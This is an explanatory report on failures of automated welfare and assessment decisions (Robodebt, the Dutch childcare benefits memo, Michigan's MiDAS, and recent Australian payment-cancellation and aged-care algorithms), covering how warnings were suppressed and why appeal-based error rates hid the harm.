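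The Royal Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, had told staff in January 2017 to stop work on a request for legal advice so that the Ombudsman would not discover that the scheme was unlawful. It found that Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, had kept quiet about the weakness of the 2017 opinion because she knew senior executives did not want to hear about it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared both women of corrupt conduct.

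### Two documents that stayed in draft

In 2017 Human Services hired PwC, for nearly A$1 million, to help fix the scheme's clumsier parts. A later minister told parliament that PwC's draft report had found the promised savings overstated and an error rate of at least 27 percent, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*. PwC stopped work on the report late in drafting. PwC partner Shane West testified that the department had been content with a presentation. InDaily's *Nod and a wink to bury negative robodebt report* (2023) reports that Holmes told him his evidence "challenges credulity".

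According to Crikey (2023), Holmes also found that Campbell had told another PwC partner, Terry Weber, on or about 6 June 2017 that the firm was not to finalize the report. The department paid the rest of the fee but never received the report. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded documents about this, PwC produced eight, none of which recorded an instruction or a decision by the department. The lack of a record is equally consistent with a spoken instruction and with no instruction.

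The following year a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging was unlawful. The ruling drew on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. This prompted officials to ask an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft concluding that the government could not work out anyone's entitlement by averaging tax office figures. Officials did not have the draft finalized or act on it, and the government went on raising debts. Thirteen months later, in September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such matters, reached essentially the same conclusion, and averaging ended within about two months.

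### The corruption findings of March 2026

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. In April 2024 the commission decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The commission reconsidered and began an investigation in April 2025. It questioned all six people and 33 other witnesses over 35 days of private hearings.

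In March 2026 it announced that two of them, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison, Campbell, Halbert and Musolino.

The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It could find corruption on the balance of probabilities, while a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. It also relied on admissions that both had made in its own hearings, which by law prosecutors cannot use against them. Withnell had admitted writing the misleading changes, and Wilson had admitted that she had probably left out the 2014 advice. Their evidence to the Royal Commission was admissible, but the investigator did not think it would be enough without those admissions.

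The commission also distinguished corruption from maladministration. Under its governing act, corrupt conduct includes breaches of public trust and conduct that harms the honest or impartial work of public officials. A careless official, or one who sincerely misreads the law, can do enormous damage without meeting that definition. The commission therefore looked only at particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and did not judge the scheme as a whole. Andrew Podger, a former senior public servant who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, did judge the whole scheme, and is quoted in *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* as calling it "a truly terrible story of maladministration".

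Morrison welcomed the findings and acknowledged significant failures in the scheme, SBS reported. ACOSS (2026) called the outcome devastating for victims. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament who had warned about the scheme in 2016, welcomed a rare moment of accountability but thought many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm. In the Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, Senator Barbara Pocock described the result as a slap on the wrist for people who had intentionally misled cabinet and the Ombudsman. She was wrong about cabinet, since the commission had specifically declined to find that it was intentionally misled.

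Wilkie is right about the mismatch, but it is built into the test, because the harm depended on the size of the scheme while corruption depends on what one person knew and intended. A better criticism is that the commission made no recommendations for prevention. It thought reforms since the Royal Commission should be enough to stop this kind of corrupt conduct, but on its own findings, corruption accounts for only two of the points at which warnings stopped. Nobody has been found corrupt over the abandoned PwC report or the neglected Clayton Utz draft, so rules aimed at corrupt officials might have changed nothing there. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes a critic who said senior public servants were still stonewalling parliament.

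### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen became coordinator of professional standards at Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority, in September 2016. A few months later a manager asked her to look at a case known internally as CAF-11 Hawaï. Investigators had suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud, and the authority had stopped benefits for parents who used it. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, rejected the authority's appeal against one of those parents. Palmen wrote her advice two days later.

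According to the trade publication Nextens, she criticized the authority for leaving some parents' objections unanswered for more than two years and for stopping benefits on the wrong legal grounds. She recommended compensating the parents through a settlement.

The finance ministry commissioned PwC's Dutch firm to trace what happened to the memo. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021) draws on 38 interviews and the digital files of 53 people. One member of the Toeslagen management team called the memo important but wanted a sentence changed. Palmen had written that she had not been involved in the decision to appeal and would have advised against it. In the new version, Toeslagen "could/should" have made a different choice. The revised sentence still admits a mistake, but it leaves out that Toeslagen had not consulted Palmen, whose job was to advise it.

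The managers discussed the memo on 14 March at an away-day, not at a regular meeting. Nobody sent it to the team's secretary, so it never entered the archive. It had no date, addressee, author's name or signature. The managers did act on part of its advice. A working group negotiated with the parents' lawyer, but Toeslagen insisted that parents hand over evidence before it paid them, a condition that had already caused much of the trouble, and the talks broke down in June. Nextens, citing the newspaper FD, reported that the authority had done nothing with the advice, which overlooks these negotiations.

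After that, the memo kept falling just outside what people were looking for:

- In autumn 2018 auditors looking for documents about the case searched file and folder names, not the contents, and missed it.
- On 4 June 2019 the responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. Palmen sent the memo to a colleague, who forwarded it to three others. PwC found no sign that it reached Snel.
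- The next day an employee asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system. The employee later said that this was to keep the reconstruction of its history clean.
- A draft factsheet prepared for Snel mentioned the memo. On 7 June officials replaced it with one on a different subject.
- In August 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the employee gathering documents for the parliamentary inquiry. The employee did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or higher.

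Members of parliament found a reference to the memo in the old factsheet, which someone had archived, and asked for the memo. By mid-October 2020, 24 employees had received it by email. Parliament received a redacted copy on 20 October and the full text in December.

One of those members, Pieter Omtzigt, charged in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the authority had withheld the memo from almost everyone for two and a half years. PwC did not judge anyone's motives. It may also have missed something, because one manager from 2017 refused to be interviewed, another employee was too ill, and Snel did not let it examine his private phone. The officials PwC interviewed gave the more ordinary reason that by June 2019 the court ruling and a critical report by the Dutch National Ombudsman had already covered the memo's substance, and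 a newer internal review had gone further. That may well explain why the memo no longer seemed useful for fixing the problem. But Snel had asked who knew about the problem in 2017, and the memo still mattered for answering that.

The last rule on the list is the most revealing, because a search limited to documents that reached the top misses any warning that managers stopped on the way up, and an inquiry needs those warnings most.

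### The steps that recur

Four ways of weakening a warning come up repeatedly in these cases. Each is also a normal part of office life.

| Step | Where it happened | Ordinary reason for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving advice in draft | PwC in Australia, Clayton Utz | The client already knows the answer |
| Narrowing the question | The 2017 opinion, the search for the Palmen memo | A limited question is quicker to answer |
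| Seeking a second opinion | The 2017 opinion | The first one was hedged or out of date |
| Summarizing away the doubt | The cabinet paper, briefings to Tudge, the edited Palmen sentence | Busy readers need short documents |

Asking for a second legal opinion is sensible when the second lawyer has to explain why the first was mistaken. The 2017 opinion offered no legal authority that anyone could weigh against the earlier reasoning, so its main effect was to give the department a more convenient opinion to cite.

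Small losses at each step also add up. The objection to averaging had to pass from the lawyers to policy officials, Human Services, the drafters of the cabinet paper, the Department of Finance and finally ministers. If each of these five links had an 80 percent chance of passing it on intact, the chance of it reaching ministers would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A second route with the same odds would raise that to about 55 percent, but only if the two routes failed independently, and in Robodebt both departments depended on the same cabinet paper.

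### Intent, ignorance or fear

Deliberate deception has the most direct evidence, but only for a few acts. Withnell and Wilson both admitted to facts that amount to it. Holmes wrote more broadly of "dishonesty and collusion" in hiding the scheme's lack of a legal basis, but the later investigation did not support all of that. The evidence is weakest for a plan to mislead cabinet, since even Withnell may have believed the scheme was legal.

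Ignorance of the law explains much of how the scheme began, but it was not the main problem. Withnell was a former school principal with degrees in literature, education and defence studies, and none in law. But in 2018 the government received clear advice from Clayton Utz and carried on. Ignorance also cannot explain Wilson's reply to the Ombudsman, who had asked for legal opinions. The reply left out the 2014 opinion, which only makes sense if somebody realized that it mattered.

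Fear better explains the middle and end of the episode. The Royal Commission described intense pressure on public servants, including senior ones. The three legal opinions also loosely fit this explanation, since the in-house lawyers were cautious in 2014 and accommodating in 2017, while the outside firm was direct. But three opinions are a tiny sample, and PwC, also an outsider but with a client to please, dropped its report.

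Fear can also grow after someone lets a warning lapse, because they have more to lose from the next one. The Royal Commission found that in 2018 Musolino exaggerated the legal case for averaging to Renee Leon, the new head of Human Services, because she feared that her silence in 2017 would come out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared her, so this account remains in dispute.

None of the three explanations fits the Palmen memo well. Palmen does not seem to have been afraid to speak, since she sent the memo to colleagues again in 2019 and 2020. The managers who read it in 2017 understood that it was important. PwC found no clear reason why the factsheet that mentioned it was replaced. Some of the people who kept it from going further may simply have been following rules about which documents counted.

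## Why the agencies' own figures hid the harm

The people who warned about Robodebt argued mostly from the law or from individual cases. Few could say what share of the debts was wrong, because the department had never tried to find out. In early 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it had not, according to excerpts from the Ombudsman's report on the Australian blog North Coast Voices (2017). The department judged the scheme by completed reviews and savings, and a wrong debt added to both. The error usually came to light only if the recipient disputed the debt and won.

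### How errors drop out of the count

An agency that learns of its mistakes only through appeals sees this error rate:

Observed error rate = true error rate × share of wrong decisions contested × share of those overturned

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 debt notices and 600 of them are wrong. If one in ten people with a wrong notice appeals, and reviewers overturn 80 percent of those 60 notices, the agency records 48 errors. Its recorded error rate is 4.8 percent, although the true rate is 60 percent.

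The agency can't work out from its 48 lost appeals that it sent 600 wrong notices. It would need to know what share of the wrong notices people contested, and it doesn't know which notices were wrong. An agency that sent only 60 wrong notices, all of them contested, would also lose 48 appeals. Even an honest manager couldn't distinguish the two agencies by their appeal figures.

Making it harder to complain lowers an agency's observed error rate. If the agency takes the phone number off its letters, as Robodebt's staff did, and the share of people contesting a wrong notice drops from 10 to 5 percent, the observed error rate halves to 2.4 percent. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) draws on research into "administrative burden", the effort and stress of dealing with a public agency, which weighs most on people who are least used to handling officials.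 According to the paper, researchers have shown such effects on access to Australian benefits but not yet on access to appeals. Appeals are probably affected too.

### Silence as proof

Before Robodebt, Centrelink averaged people's income only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the result was about right. Under Robodebt, it averaged income automatically whenever a recipient had not supplied other information that Centrelink accepted, according to the Royal Commission extracts published by Self-Employed Australia.

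Michigan also treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against companies that helped build and manage MiDAS, describes the procedure. When the system detected a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, the agency found that they had knowingly and intentionally misled it, although the software had no way of assessing intent. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when claimants indicated that any mistake was unintentional. The agency's previous questionnaire had warned claimants that not answering would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not.

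Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people stay silent more often than innocent ones. In the example above, suppose that 5 percent of the 400 people with a correct notice also contest it. Of the 920 people who say nothing, 540, or 59 percent, have a wrong notice. Among all recipients the figure was 60 percent, so the agency has learned almost nothing from the silence. It would learn more if innocent people nearly always replied, but in the Robodebt pilots only about 40 percent of all recipients got in touch.

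### What Michigan found when it checked

Michigan is the best real test of the formula because the state eventually rechecked the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The first round produced the famous 93 percent. It covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported, and the error rate applied to those that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which are less well known:

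| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, not appealed | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, passed to an investigator, not appealed | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | Not part of the review |

In total, reviewers reversed about 44,100 of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, or 70 percent. The appeals could not have revealed this, because even if claimants had won all 4,955 of them, the agency would have seen an error rate of only 7.3 percent.

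Another figure should have worried managers. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings they heard and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure alone would have somewhat exaggerated the problem. An official who wanted reassurance could instead have divided successful appeals by all findings, but that would have put the error rate far too low. Many errors had not yet reached a judge, since the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

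The error rate was 93 percent in the first round but 85 percent overall. If the first round covered only cases that the computer had decided alone, the rate among the remaining 17,768 must have been about 75 percent. The first batch was therefore unrepresentative despite its size, and a much smaller random sample would have given a better estimate of the overall rate.

These are error rates for findings of fraud, not for debts. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. That defends part of the original work, but only weakly, because the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, faced a demand for US$34,475, including US$28,380 in penalties.

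Michigan also averaged earnings. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly across weeks when an employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible records. The agency concluded that one plaintiff had earned US$733.45 every week for about three months. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers an interim batch of 14,454 cases in which staff had been involved. Reviewers reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72 percent of the reversals the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. Reviewers reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't, so some of the reversed fraud findings were unproven rather than false.

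### How few Robodebt cases reached a tribunal

Australia has no equivalent of Michigan's review, but Terry Carney estimates in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal dealt with 0.05 percent of the unlawful debts. Carney is the law professor whose article had influenced the 2018 tribunal decision against averaging. He counts 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people, so the tribunal dealt with around 400 debts. Even if recipients had won every case, counting only those rulings as errors would have given an error rate of 0.05 percent for a method that was unlawful every time the department relied on it.

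Carney's figure is a good measure of how rarely anyone independent reviewed a debt. It is not the share of people who got a correction, because some persuaded the department to drop or reduce the debt without going to the tribunal. Others did owe some money, even though the department had no lawful basis for the amount.

Carney counts 220 tribunal rulings that the scheme was unlawful. The government appealed none of them. Each ruling concerned only one person's debt, so a count of errors would have shown 220, even though the reasoning applied to all the other debts.

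### The Dutch assumption of guilt

The Dutch tax authority could be wrong about a whole group of parents at once. In the CAF-11 case, the subject of the Palmen memo, it stopped parents' benefits because it suspected their childminding agency. Stopping benefits before checking each family is reasonable only if most of the families are cheating. OpenGlobalRights argues that the design of the authority's risk-scoring tool reflected a similar assumption, that people without Dutch nationality were more likely to commit fraud.

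When officials assume that most of the families they suspect are committing fraud, their own investigations can seem to confirm it. For example, they might suspect 300 families and believe that 80 percent are committing fraud, when only 30 families, or 10 percent, are. They stop everyone's payments and ask for complete paperwork. Of the 270 honest families, 60 percent have a gap somewhere, such as a missing signature or an old contract, and officials count those 162 as fraudulent too. They now count 192 of the 300 families as fraudulent, or 64 percent, and can feel that their estimate was roughly right.

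Appeals would have corrected the impression given by the agencies' figures slowly at best, because some objections went unanswered for years, and an unanswered objection isn't recorded as an error.

### Did recipients have a fair chance to correct the record?

The Australian department argued that its first letter only asked for information, so the system had worked if a recipient replied and turned out to owe nothing. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that the Ombudsman accepted this argument in 2017. About 20 percent of cases ended without a debt after the person supplied more information, a rate consistent with the old manual process, and his office was satisfied that the calculations were accurate as long as the department had all the right information.

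Any check of old records will flag some people who did nothing wrong, and asking them is better than assuming they owe money. But the comparison with the manual process is misleading. Compliance officers used to check with employers, so there was usually some evidence behind the debts that remained. Under Robodebt, the 80 percent of cases still counted as debts included everyone who had never replied.

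The 20 percent figure also probably understates how many people owed nothing. About 40 percent of people replied in the pilots. If the same share replied in the full scheme, half of those who replied owed nothing, and if the people who didn't reply were similar, half of all cases should have ended without a debt. If 60 percent replied, a third of all cases should have. Neither estimate includes people who owed something but much less than the department claimed.

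Complaint numbers were no better a guide to the harm. According to Computerworld, the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the new system's debts between November 2016 and January 2017. If the department kept sending 20,000 letters a week for at least eight weeks of that period, there were fewer than two complaints for every 1,000 letters.

The reasons people didn't respond were more mixed in the federal case in Michigan. Cahoo had agreed to receive notices online and admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and conceded that she was responsible for keeping her address current. She also conceded that she had misreported her wages, but said it was a mistake. A notice to Michelle Davison came back as undeliverable. She later gave the agency her new address by phone, but it never sent the questionnaire again. Some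 of this was the claimants' fault, but none of it shows whether they meant to commit fraud, and the agency knew from returned mail that some of them had never received the questionnaire. The notices allowed 30 days to appeal, and many people first heard of the debt after that.

### What a random sample would have shown

An agency can get around the formula by checking decisions that nobody has contested. The department could have picked 400 debts at random, about 2 percent of one week's letters, and given them to the compliance officers who used to do this work by hand. The officers would have phoned each person, asked for payslips or bank statements and, if necessary, contacted the employer. If 60 percent of the debts were wrong, as in the example, the error rate in the sample would have been within about 5 percentage points of that 19 times out of 20. Even 20 files would probably have been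 enough to reveal the problem. An agency that believed its error rate was 4.8 percent would have expected about one mistake among them and found about 12.

Some cases would have stayed unresolved because the employer had closed or nobody had kept the payslips, but officers could still have estimated the error rate. If they had found 200 wrong debts, 120 correct ones and 80 they couldn't settle, the rate would have been between 50 and 70 percent. The checks would have had to be thorough, unlike the quick first check in the Dutch repair operation, which missed many victims.

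The department may not have needed a sample to see that something was wrong. According to Carney's interview, the department's own data showed that only 7 percent of recipients had the stable fortnightly earnings that averaging assumes.

A sample like this costs little, so the agencies' failure to take one needs explaining. The evidence about motives is thin, but the incentives are fairly clear. An official who ordered a sample and got a good result would have gained little, since their superiors already believed the scheme worked. A bad result would have threatened savings already counted in the budget and left a document that the Ombudsman could ask for. Not knowing was therefore safer for every official involved, including those who would have wanted to fix the problem.

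Michigan's agency did check, but only at the request of Congressman Sander Levin and after it had stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Until then its mistakes had been bringing in money. The state put penalties and interest from people accused of fraud into a special fund, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that these had grown from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million. The legislature had just taken US$10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget when the 93 percent error rate became public in December 2016.

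## Automated decisions in public agencies in 2025 and 2026

In July 2023, the Royal Commission gave Australian officials a detailed account of how automated welfare decisions go wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since found serious fault with two more federal systems. One cancelled people's unemployment payments without anyone considering a question the law required them to consider. The other decides how much home care older people receive, and the professionals who assess them cannot change the result.

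### A law that changed and software that did not

In 2018 the government introduced the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of penalties for people on unemployment payments who miss compulsory tasks, such as job applications and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules and for most of the software. Private employment companies record most of the missed tasks as demerits, and Services Australia, the payments agency, decides on the penalties. A person with enough demerits enters a "penalty zone", where a first failure costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, the payment stops for four weeks and the person has to reapply.

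Until April 2022, the law required the government to impose the penalty unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

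The software did not change. A Services Australia officer decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The computer then cancelled the payment immediately. An officer was involved in every one of these decisions but answered only the first of the two legal questions, and nobody answered the second.

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had never intended the amendment to change anything in practice. Its policy staff thought the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. The lawyers later said they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions. In April 2021, Services Australia wrote that it was "critically important" to discuss the removal of "must". At a meeting four days later, DEWR explained that the bill was meant to support existing processes,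 and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The bill went to parliament a month later.

The assurance that nothing would change resembles the promise in Robodebt's cabinet paper. A manager knew in 2015 that the Robodebt promise was misleading, but officials at both agencies in this case seem to have believed the assurance. Nothing in the Ombudsman's account suggests that anyone hid a warning, so rules against deceiving colleagues would not have helped.

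Both agencies also had quality checks, but none found the error in the 17 months before outside lawyers pointed it out. Reviewers mostly checked whether staff had correctly followed the existing procedure, which was itself unlawful. Random samples can miss this kind of error. Reviewing 400 Robodebt files would have exposed the false debts because payslips would have contradicted them, but the files on these cancellations would have looked in order unless reviewers compared each one with the Act.

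Parliament had foreseen some of the danger, and the 2022 law also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, transparency and human rights in online employment services. Officials drafted it in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission reported, the department delayed the framework to keep it consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions, which was a response to Robodebt. The Ombudsman thought the department should have issued the rules and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is still considering the replies, more than four years after parliament imposed the duty.

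### Ten months from the first doubt to the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July 2024 its secretary, Natalie James, paused the cancellations. The final advice arrived in September 2024.

James's response compares well with Robodebt, because she acted on a draft without a court case forcing her to, while Robodebt officials left the Clayton Utz draft unfinished and went on raising debts for more than a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still criticised the department for not stopping once it had the March draft. He concluded that DEWR had apparently chosen to let job seekers bear the risk of unlawful decisions instead of bearing it itself. The agencies made 985 of these cancellations in just under 27 months, or about 37 a month.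 At that rate, they made more than 350 during the ten months of delay, including over 100 after the draft arrived.

The department did not announce the pause when it began, and it did not brief the Ombudsman until late November 2024. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people that they could lose their payment if they missed another task, although the cancellations had been on hold for seven months.

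James widened the pause in September 2024 and again in March 2025, until it covered all reductions and cancellations for missed tasks. She accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations in DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) and said she would not restart any of these reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful. The pause was a robust safeguard by the definition used for Robodebt, because it stopped the unlawful decisions themselves and not just the clumsier parts of the website. It is less certain how much pressure the pause had to withstand.

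A Deloitte review finished in June 2025 gave no assurance that the system's decisions were sound. Brookes reports in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* that the review also found that senior officials directly accountable for the program were still unaware of its defects in May 2025, although James had already acknowledged them publicly. Deloitte found that New Zealand, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands all relied less on automation than Australia to enforce such rules.

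### How many people were affected

The counts in circulation refer to different groups:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 964 people, 985 cancellations | Payments cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024 without anyone using the new discretion |
| 45 people | Payments cancelled automatically after the July 2024 pause, under a separate rule on failing to "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks |
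| 1,165 people | Two software errors that kept people in the penalty zone too long |
| 73 people, 99 penalties | A third error, which the repairs to the first two had caused |
| 88 people | A fourth error, present since 2018, which put people in the penalty zone too early |

The first two rows add up to 1,009 people. The number of cancellations is higher, at least 1,030, because some of the 964 people lost their payment more than once.

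The reconnection rule may matter far more than the rest of the table. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the rule in a single year before the pause. A footnote in the Ombudsman's second report cites a September 2025 Guardian analysis with a headline figure of more than 300,000 unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman knew of concerns about the rule but did not investigate it, so the 964 confirmed cases come from only one provision.

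### Compensation and restart

The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), came out in December and covered what happened to the 964 people. Of these, 46 percent were First Nations people, who made up about 16 percent of those using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

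DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. The others could send in more information, and anyone who had lost more than the benefit, for instance by borrowing money to pay the rent, had to make a separate claim. In its first letter, the department did not tell people when or why it had cancelled their payment.

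The Ombudsman called this approach unfair. The department had some reason for it, since compensation schemes normally pay for actual loss, and some of these people would have lost their payment under a lawful process too. But it was asking people to reconstruct events from up to three years earlier because its own officials had failed to consider them at the time. Robodebt recipients faced much the same demand when they had to find old payslips.

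In August 2026, the present secretary, Simon Duggan, said penalties would resume only once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software complied with the law (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). Cancellations under the reconnection rule and suspensions for refusing a job resumed on 26 October 2026. The penalties in the original 2022 amendment remain on hold until early 2027, and the government has promised to involve people in key parts of those decisions where the law requires it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports A$44 million in funding for repairs, much of it for human decision-makers.

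Welfare organisations on the department's advisory group objected to the restart, and The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that they had asked the government to drop it. Duggan can cite testing, new guidance and software changes, but no outside body had to approve the restart. The Ombudsman's recommendation left the decision to the secretary.

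### An assessment that assessors cannot change

Since November 2025 a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined what government-funded help older Australians receive at home. The idea of a single assessment came from the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, which in 2021 recommended replacing two existing assessment programs, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Independent review of IAT trial data* (2026). Part of the aim was for people with the same needs to get the same help wherever they lived.

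An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers. One algorithm assigns the person a funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. Both follow fixed rules and do not use machine learning. The assessor cannot override the result, even if they consider it clinically wrong.

HelloCare (2025) reports that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. Assessors had lost this power by the launch. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* refers to released emails in which the department warned the aged care minister, three days before the launch, that assessors would be unable to overrule the algorithm. If that is accurate, the minister knew, but too late to change the rules without delaying the launch.

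In the employment case, the software prevented officials from using discretion that parliament had given them. The aged care software allowed for discretion, but the rules removed it. An unlawful system is at least straightforward to stop once someone accepts that it is unlawful. An older person whose assessment follows the rules but is still wrong is in a weaker position, because a reviewer may have nothing to correct if the computer applied the rules correctly.

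### What the Ombudsman found, and what he did not test

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026, the same day the employment penalties resumed. His main conclusion was that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). He called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not tell how answers became results, and found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. The department had published information on the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

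Orange City Life quotes a harsher passage, in which Anderson said that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules and perhaps still did. He also criticized its supervision of the organizations that carry out the assessments. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays the Guardian's coverage, the department had not checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The assessment organizations hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*.

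In defence of its testing, the department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. However, Aged Care Guide reports evidence to a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the launch. These accounts can both be true, because asking thousands of people the questions shows whether the questions work, but not whether the rules that convert the answers into funding give sensible results. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

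His findings concern the law, the department's explanations and its supervision. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. One complaint in the report came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes that a single case is not a statistical evaluation.

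Requests for review are the closest thing to a measure of the error rate, but they have the same weakness as appeals in Robodebt and Michigan. The department received 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the old system, and had received 989 under the new one when it reported its progress in early June 2026. It had finalized 606 of these, affirming 92 results and varying or setting aside 132. The rest included 215 withdrawn requests and 102 with no legal standing. Of the results that reviewers either affirmed or changed, they changed 59 percent. But if assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, there were roughly 117,000 in the seven months after the launch, and the 132 changed results were about 0.1 percent of them. The true error rate could be almost anywhere between 0.1 and 59 percent.

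According to an article in Aged Care Insite, errors are to be expected because the tool combines 11 separately validated questionnaires, each of which is sometimes wrong. For illustration, if each had a 5 percent chance of misjudging a given person and the errors were independent, at least one would be wrong for 43 percent of people. Many of those errors would be too small to change a person's funding level, though, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Only a comparison with careful assessments by independent clinicians would show how often the tool assigns the wrong level.

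A total ban on overrides is a crude solution to a reasonable concern. Assessors disagree with one another, and if they can raise a person's funding, the outcome may depend on who visits or how well a family argues. Assessors who feel sorry for a client also have reason to be generous with public money. The department could instead let assessors replace a result if they give written reasons, and then check whether some do so unusually often. It could also use those records to find which rules in the algorithm produce results that clinicians reject. Without an override, it has to learn this from complaints, which the Ombudsman found it used too little.

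### The government's reply

One of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that the officials responsible for assessments could replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation rather than accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. Anderson doubted that referring cases to the department would be enough.

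Ministers conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right". They expect a new review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. They have also announced an independent review of the funding and priority rules, which they plan to publish and present to parliament in the first half of 2027. If the independent review tests clinical accuracy, its findings will come more than a year after the tool began deciding people's care.

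The government's opponents have moved faster. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion. HelloCare (2026) says the bill would also let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. According to the petition, the Senate has passed a bill to put people back in charge and the government is blocking it. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called for immediate legislation in an interim report at the end of November.

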